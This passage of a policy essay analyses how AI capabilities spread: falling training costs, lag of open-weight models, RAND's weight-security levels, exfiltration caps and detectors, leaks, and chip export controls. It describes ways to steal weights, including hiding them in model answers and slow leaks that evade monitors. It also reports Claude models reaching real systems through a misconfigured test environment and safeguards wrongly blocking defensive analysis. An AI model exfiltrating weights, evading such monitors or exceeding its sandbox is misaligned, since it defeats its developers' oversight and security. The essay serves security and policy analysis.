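Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes *g* about 3. In December 2025, the research institute Epoch AI put it at about 6, with a range from 1 (no fall) to 50. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls.

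These estimates cover how much better methods and data reduce the compute required, but the price of compute also changes. If each year the compute required fell by a factor of 3 and a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute, the cost would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year. A chip shortage could instead raise the price of compute.

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different models. Epoch AI publishes models' scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and estimates of the training compute for some of the models. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about a sixth of that and scores 133. Since the later model also scores higher, this pair implies that *g* is at least 2.8.

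A different pair of models gives a very different estimate of *g*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May both score 142, but R1 used about an eighth of the compute. If three months of progress had caused the whole difference, *g* would be nearly 4,000. More likely, DeepSeek was already using compute more efficiently in February, or R1 benefited from other models' outputs. The compute estimates may also be wrong. The compute a follower needs therefore need not start at *C*<sub>0</sub>, because the leader may have used more than was necessary even at the time.

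The catch-up rate seems more relevant to the proliferation argument, since it describes what followers need. But it may include savings that depend on learning from a leader's answers or papers, and those savings could shrink if leaders shared less. The range from 3 to 60 is too wide to usefully forecast when a small group could train a particular system. But at any of these rates, money stops being much of an obstacle for a medium-sized company within a few years.

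### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can measure the lag (the time until open-weight models catch up with leading closed ones) without knowing *g*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

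The result depends on what counts as catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average lag was six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

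Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the comparison leaves those out. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months.

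The UK's AI Security Institute separately measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The tests included individual tasks and attacks on simulated networks, according to The Decoder. The results cover only hacking by two leading Chinese models, so they don't show how far behind open-weight models are in biology or in general. They also don't show how long defenders need to prepare.

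Other measurements give similar lags. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an overall lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly. The trend is less clear, since AISI finds that the lag in hacking has shrunk, while Epoch AI finds that the general lag has grown slightly.

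At *g* = 3, four months of progress lowers the cost of a fixed capability by only about 31%. Companies that catch up this quickly must therefore have other advantages, such as large budgets, unusually efficient methods or use of the leaders' outputs. The lag combines the effects of all of these, so we can't tell from it how much longer the followers would take without distillation or published research.

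The lag and the falling cost also affect different people. With *g* = 6, a hobbyist with $10,000 would have to wait about five years to afford to train an equivalent of the $100 million model. But if a company rebuilds the capability and publishes the weights, the hobbyist can download them within months and use them on any machine able to run them. How widely a capability spreads may therefore depend more on how quickly a company rebuilds it and releases the weights than on a typical user's budget.

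### When rebuilding is the cheaper route

A rebuilt system never had the original's safety limit, so the original's resistance to tampering doesn't affect it. If removing the limit takes twenty or a thousand times as much fine-tuning, that delays only people who have the original's weights. A rival that trains its own model takes just as long even if those weights are impossible to modify.

Rebuilding also limits how much tamper resistance can help against people who have the file, because they can choose the cheaper route. If removing the limit costs *K* and rebuilding costs *C*(*t*), an unrestricted system costs them the smaller of the two. The most expensive attack in the earlier conversion from tokens to money cost about $200,000. Rebuilding a model that cost $100 million to train becomes cheaper than that after about 5.7 years at *g* = 3, 3.5 years at *g* = 6, and 1.5 years at *g* =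 60. Stronger tamper resistance raises the cost of an unrestricted system only until that point, after which anyone who can afford the training no longer needs the file.

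## Guarding the weights so that no copy is made

Even a limit that is easy to remove, such as refusal training, can hold if nobody outside the developer gets the weights. Weight security is therefore meant to make the second premise of the proliferation argument false, while tamper resistance is meant to make the third false.

### Running the model as a service

Shevlane recommended structured access, in which customers use the model on the developer's machines, so the developer can notice misuse and respond to it. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

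A developer can also withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US directive of June 2026. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the directive, writing that the Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the withdrawal took a useful model away from defenders even though attackers could get similar help from other models.

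Customers also have to accept the developer's mistakes. When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified attempts to analyse the attack as attacks and blocked them. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reports.

Outsiders can get past a model's access controls without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, members of a private chat group began using Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, although only selected partners were meant to have access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group built simple websites with the model, and Anthropic found no sign that they had got beyond the contractor's environment. A developer can cancel stolen credentials, so this is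 much less serious than losing the weights.

### RAND's security levels

The standard account of how to protect the weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, one for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

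| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, a record of every sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
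| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, weights protected while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The measures up to SL2 are mostly good practice for any company. From SL3 on, the developer has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or through an employee's computer, so it gives fewer people access to the weights. At SL4, the developer can no longer rely on software at the most important points and has to build protections into the hardware. One of these is confidential computing, which shields data even while a chip is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major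 improvement, but it was not ready for commercial use in 2024.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Part of the difficulty is that SL5 requires isolation, but under structured access, a copy that answers customers' questions can't be completely cut off from the network. RAND would keep the stored copies offline, and it recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and allow only the kinds of access a model needs.

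Strong protection against one method of theft doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A developer can secure its main servers well and still lose the weights through a forgotten second copy. Some attacks are also cheaper than many security experts realise. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, but attackers can try more than once. If the defences stop 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a failed one may alert the developer or teach the attacker something. But defences that would probably stop any one attack may still fail against a state that keeps trying.

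The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer has to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. The levels are therefore useful for comparing developers, but they don't measure how likely a theft is.

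### A large file behind a slow connection

One advantage for defenders is that the weights of a leading model are an unusually large secret. If a model has *N* weights, each weight takes up *b* bytes, and data can leave at a rate of *r* bytes per second, copying the file out takes

*t* = *Nb* / *r*

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A line that carries one gigabit (10<sup>9</sup> bits) per second can transmit this in about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, transmitting the weights takes 100 days.

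| Size of the file | 1-gigabit line, no cap | Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | Cap of 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gigabytes (gpt-oss-120b at half a byte per weight) | 8 minutes | 6 days | 60 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 2.7 years | 27 years |

A cap on how fast data can leave the servers gives the developer time to notice a theft of the weights and stop it. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It said then that it expected eventually to set them so low that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even after breaking deep into its systems.

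A slow theft is also worth less to the thief. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months, so a thief who takes that long to extract a model could probably download one of similar general ability for free by the time they finish. A cap of about 8 gigabytes a day would make extracting a one-terabyte file take that long. The thief would still gain in areas where open-weight models are further behind.

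A cap on outgoing data also limits answers to customers. At about four bytes per token, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day allows 2.5 billion tokens. If the answers in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens, those accounts alone received about 6.6 gigabytes a day, two-thirds of the cap. A company with millions of customers therefore can't apply such a low cap to all its traffic, though it can apply one to machines that store the weights without serving customers. RAND's experts debated output limits heatedly. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely harm legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm it severely.

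If the developer can't cap the answers tightly, it can inspect them. An attacker who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks answers for hidden data. It estimates that these checks would lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds that such checks can restrict the leak but never stop it, because the server has to produce answers. Some very slow leaks escaped detection in its tests. They might be too slow for stealing a whole model but fast enough for a small secret such as an encryption key.

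Large weight files can also seem harder to steal than they are, because a thief may compress them first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still describes strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences.

A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out of the building. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so an employee or a burglar could remove in a minute what would take 100 days to send over the capped connection. This is why RAND's higher levels include guards, searches and a ban on personal devices near the weights. The cap also has to exempt legitimate transfers, such as when a developer sends the weights to a cloud company whose machines it rents. The cloud company's security then matters as much as the developer's own.

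### What developers claim to achieve

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. The security protections consisted of more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise any access to the weights. The policy then in force required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". This meant protecting against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The requirement is close to RAND's SL3.

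In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the required level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

Outside assessments are similar. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither was fully at SL3. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI replied that it has many layers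 of protection and uses AI in some of them, but it did not state its level.

Anthropic's own admission is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, though unnamed sources and one named expert can't replace a published audit. A capable state could therefore probably steal the weights of a leading model if it made the theft a high priority, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say how likely it would be to succeed.

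Some remaining gaps are in basic practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND rules this out from SL2 on. Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a contractor's test environment. A similar mistake could expose machines that hold weights, though these incidents were not thefts of weights.

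According to Rosen, better security would require companies to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require companies to do much more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets out detailed requirements meant to keep research productive and let developers keep updating their data centres.

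### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leak happened in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online. Meta had been giving them to researchers who applied for access. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts these as one definite and one arguable case in which the public irreversibly obtained one of the most capable models of its time. Both models leaked after being shared legitimately, so a cap on outgoing data would not have prevented either leak.

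More recently, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group took account information and credentials. In the second, intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach the company's own systems, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. These intruders also accessed the unfinished weights of a few customers' models, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* also mentions "partially created" models, but links them to the first break-in.

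There is no evidence that these were leading models, and the criminals' main aim was apparently to steal credentials and resell access to AI services. The case is weak evidence about security at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it shows that a company's weights can be exposed through a supplier's supplier, since Fireworks' customers depended on a cloud provider that many of them had probably never dealt with.

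The short list of public cases is poor evidence of how often states steal weights. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain undetected for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide the theft and use the model privately.

### How long a guarded file stays valuable

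Weight security protects every kind of limit on an AI's capabilities, as well as the AI's good values. As long as nobody else has the weights, a filter works as well as leaving the knowledge out of the model. The developer then doesn't have to decide before training which documents to remove, and can keep the full ability available to trusted customers.

But a single theft ends all of this protection permanently, because a developer can't recall a stolen file the way it can repair a broken filter. Only the limits in the weights would remain, and they would do little to stop the most likely thief. Anyone able to steal from a developer with SL3 security is probably working for a state, which could easily afford to remove those limits. Tamper resistance would matter more if the thief published the file, or if it leaked by accident, because many of the new holders would have little money or skill.

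Rivals can also rebuild a system without the file by using the methods behind it, which are much harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that these methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can pass one on. Caps on data transfer don't stop leaks this small. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #192* that in October 2026 a team of authorised testers used flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the chat program its staff use for much of their work. A real intruder might have learned a good deal about how Anthropic builds its models without touching the weights.

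How soon others can build an equally capable model also determines how long the security has to last. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of theft each year. Open-weight models take four months on average to catch up, and the chance of losing the file in that time is about 3%. Over five years it is 41%. A developer with close rivals therefore has a good chance of keeping its file secret for as long as the secret matters, but the secrecy gains it only a few months. A developer that is years ahead has much more to protect, and for much longer.

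## Limits enforced through chips and computing power

A thief can copy a model's weights a thousand times in an afternoon, but a smuggler can't copy an advanced chip. Very few factories make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips sold by Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A rival needs chips whether it steals a model or trains its own, so governments can try to limit what others do with AI by limiting their access to chips.

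Memory and speed caps like those Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed don't apply to a copy on another machine. A chipmaker can instead sell weakened chips, which limit every machine that contains them. A government can also control who gets chips and how many. Each chip then keeps its full strength, but the controls limit what an owner can do with all their chips together.

Limiting the number of chips restricts training a model much more than running a finished one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. At one byte per weight, V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Someone with a copy can therefore run it on eight chips, though serving millions of users would take far more.

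### Chips sold in weakened form

In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Nvidia responded with a limiter that recognised the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed them to roughly half speed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 card with the limiter. |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally publishes a driver (the software that operates the card) that turns the limiter off. |
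| May 2021 | Nvidia extends a revised limiter to new versions of several other cards. |
| August 2021 | A mining program restores about 70% of full speed. |
| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash releases a program that restores full speed. |
| September 2022 | Ethereum switches to a system that needs no mining. |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limiter from its drivers. |

The mining limiter on graphics cards failed, but it slowed miners down for most of the 19 months between its launch and the end of Ethereum mining. Once somebody had found a way to unlock the cards, anyone could download a program to do it, which made the limiter easy to defeat on a large scale. So even though hardware can't be copied, a hardware limit that software can remove has the same weakness as a model's refusals.

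The H800 had a different kind of limit, which no program could unlock. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia had to get below only one. It made the H800 for China by cutting the data exchange speed of its H100 chip from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI training.

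DeepSeek's paper on V3 reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. V3 consists of many specialised parts spread across machines, so the chips constantly exchange data. Without countermeasures, they would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

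The engineers arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. They limited each token to four machines and avoided a common method of splitting single calculations across chips, which needs especially fast links. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication, although engineers with H100s might have reserved some too.

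The H800's slower links between chips made training harder but didn't prevent it, and DeepSeek's V3 still outscored GPT-4. DeepSeek might have trained a better model on H100s, so V3's success doesn't show that the restriction had no effect. But limiting one property of a chip gives engineers a reason to find methods that depend less on that property. In October 2023 the United States removed the link-speed threshold and restricted the H800 too.

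Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly weakened ones, while the Chinese company Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips.

### Location checks

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of the software that operates it, that helps enforce a rule about how the chip is used. A chip with such a mechanism can run at full performance for an approved owner, unlike a chip that has been weakened.

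The simplest mechanism reports where the chip is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains why satellite positioning is unsuitable: the signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. The proposed alternative uses trusted "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. If signals travel at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark is at most

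*d* = *vt* / 2

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. From Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the exchange would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, since otherwise a different machine near the server could reply in its place.

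Location verification has several weaknesses. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an assessment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but often not one data centre from the next. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, and well-resourced adversaries may be able to fake a permitted location. A chip disconnected from the internet won't reply at all, so the authorities can infer that something is wrong but not where the chip went.

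CSET thinks timed signals are the best way to track AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about CSET's report, describes how the researchers compared inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. Only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. CSET would use inspections to follow up on suspicious results. The signals can generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET considers it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

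*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that location verification software could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Cybersecurity specialists worry more about what else the software might do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares such mechanisms to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for phones whose encryption the authorities could unlock. Manufacturers hardly used the chip, and support for the plan collapsed because of the security risks. The comparison is stronger for a mechanism that can switch a chip off than for one that only answers a timed signal, though any added software can contain flaws.

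### Licences that expire and limits on clusters

Unlike a location check, a licence could stop a smuggled chip from working, even if nobody found the chip. An authority would issue a digitally signed licence for a particular chip, valid for a certain time or number of operations. The chip would verify the signature with a built-in key, track its use, and slow down or stop when the licence ran out. The owner would then have to apply for a new one, and the authority could ask them to show where the chip was and what it was for.

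The same feature would give whoever controls the signing keys power over other people's data centres. A government could use it to pressure an ally, and anyone who stole the keys could issue licences to anybody. The chip would also have to withstand being taken apart by its owner, a harder problem than Nvidia faced with its mining limiter because the owner might be a state.

A limit on clusters would target large training runs directly. Training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, while most other uses need far fewer. A chip could allow fast connections only to a fixed group of perhaps a few hundred others, and slow connections to everything else. DeepSeek coped with the H800's links, which run at less than half the normal speed, so connections between groups would have to be much slower than that. Researchers would still look for training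 methods that need less communication.

| Mechanism | Effect on a smuggled chip | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location software that the customer installs | Reports where it is, as long as the software keeps running | In use |
| Timed signals from trusted servers | Reveal that it is outside its permitted region, or that it has stopped replying | Prototypes |
| Expiring licence | Stops it or slows it down | Proposal |
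| Limit on clusters | Keeps it from joining a large training run | Proposal |

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose timed signals or "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that owners could move chips before an announced audit, which is why inspectors visit nuclear sites at short notice. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), companies' sworn statements would count too.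 A smuggler would presumably sign one, so much of the law's effect depends on which option the department picks.

In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill and once designed computer chips, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. The trade associations wanted global-scale tests before any requirement. The group calls this a catch-22 because the associations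 also opposed using the technology.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Under the chip bill, chips could be located but not disabled. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which analyses a draft, notes that the draft put off stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Foster had originally wanted to go further, telling Reuters that unlicensed chips should be unable to start up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence.

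Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips, and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's servers that collects readings and sends them to an Nvidia service. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, cryptographic signatures also confirm that the hardware is genuine and properly configured. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, lacks this check.

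On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to companies that refuse, or how the tool would establish a chip's location during an audit. The requirement could expose a neocloud that secretly resells its chips, but not smugglers who buy chips through a university or a shell company and never connect them to Nvidia's service.

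### Export controls and smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but it has changed the limit several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications to sell the H200 there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of the number sold to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and a 25% tariff applied. Blackwell and newer chips stayed off limits.

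Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped these sales. Nvidia gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Chinese government had also restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

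Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips matter a lot. Two other bills attached to the defence package would go further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, and the Match Act would restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make chips.

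Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain, because they have to include cases that nobody has found.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |
| Estimate cited by CSET | 2024 and 2025 | over 450,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |

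An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. CNAS (2025) used a statistical model to extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The lower end of its range is therefore fairly well supported, but the rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

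Investigators have traced much smaller amounts in detail. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a report by the nonprofit C4ADS, which found $13.4 million of chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. The report also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million in about half a year. These cases show how smuggling works but are little help in estimating its total size.

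Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 320 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, so export controls haven't kept China from training models of that size. They may still limit the largest projects. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, compared with 20 million that the leading chip designers have produced. On these figures, China has access to about 14% of the supply, which its companies must divide among training, research and serving customers.

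Recent evidence suggests that Chinese developers also use chips that the United States doesn't let them buy. Researchers at UnemploymentLabs examined the published weights of several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. The random numbers that a model starts from depend partly on how many processing units its chips have, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the patterns match Blackwell chips. The patterns don't show where the chips were, and renting them abroad may have been legal, so the finding doesn't prove smuggling. But it suggests that a ban on selling chips to a country doesn't always keep its companies from using them.

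### A cap on computing power

Export controls limit computing power only in some countries. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping everyone at 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second to run one. The training cap is about 48 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and the running cap is roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100 chips. Laws would set the caps, and security features in the chips would help enforce them.

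Aguirre wants to prevent AI that combines autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, while keeping AI that remains a tool. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that smaller and more specialised systems would still provide almost everything people want from AI and a large industry could continue under the caps. It calls for a major government programme to develop the security features, building on existing export controls.

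This limit would also apply to anyone who copied a laboratory's design, unlike a cap on that laboratory's own machine. A thief who wanted to train a larger version would need many chips, and those chips would enforce the same cap. The proposal therefore answers the memory-cap version of the proliferation argument better than any limit inside a model does, provided nearly all large collections of chips have the security features. The millions of chips already in use don't have them, so inspectors would have to monitor those chips in other ways until they wore out or became obsolete.

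The main objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Aguirre replies that governments can lower the cap. To keep a capability out of reach, the cap would have to fall each year by the same factor *g* as the compute needed for it. The table applies this to Aguirre's training cap, using the range of published estimates of *g*. It gives the number of H100s needed to reach the cap in a 100-day training run, assuming that each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about 40% of its peak. The number starts at 290,000.

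| Yearly factor *g* | H100s after 2 years | H100s after 5 years | Years until the cap falls below GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32,000 | 1,200 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 37 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1,100 | less than 1 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 80 | less than 1 | 0.9 |

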